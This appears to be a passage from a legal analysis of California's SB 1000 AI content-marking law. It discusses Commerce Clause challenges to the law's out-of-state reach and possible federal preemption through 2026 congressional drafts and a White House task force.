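The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. SB 1000 treats developers in Texas and Fresno alike, so a claim of discrimination would be weak.

The Act's geographic reach is a better target for a legal challenge. A covered provider must mark "any" qualifying content that its system creates, not only content made for Californians. If a Texan uses a Texas company's generator to make a picture for a Texas newspaper, the Act, read literally, requires a mark as long as Californians can also use the generator. A court could avoid this result by applying the usual presumption that California's statutes don't apply outside the state.

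Even the literal reading might survive a challenge. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states. It held that large effects elsewhere do not automatically make a state law invalid. A challenger would have to show that the burden clearly outweighed the local benefits. Harbor would struggle to show this because it can use one file design in California, Washington and the European Union. The two founders have better evidence of a burden, but they could also block Californian users, as some websites do when a state's rules are too much trouble.

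### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could make most of these arguments unnecessary by overriding the Act. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft's wording, which would stop states from creating or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

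This probably would not cover all of California's Act. The state could argue that the Act regulates what a public product puts in its files, not how a company develops the model. A provider could answer that it has to build the marks into the system, and that the Act applies to people who "create" and "code" such systems. The duties of platforms and camera makers would probably remain in force either way, but platforms would have fewer marks to show if generators stopped adding them.

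The timing of a three-year ban on enforcement could matter for the speech software used by the teacher in Fresno. If the ban began in mid-2027 and covered the Act, it would last until mid-2030, so California could not enforce the marking duty for assistive systems when their exemption ended in 2029.

By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Its effect on SB 1000 would depend on how broadly Congress defined those laws, since marking images has little to do with regulating dangerous models. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

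The White House has also opposed state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would still have to persuade a judge with a legal argument, such as the one about interstate commerce. In late September 2026, while Newsom was considering that year's AI bills, leaders of top AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

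If Congress overrode the Act, Harbor would still have to mark its videos for the European Union and China. The two founders could drop their marks if they served only American customers, and so could many of the other small developers SB 1000 brought under the law.
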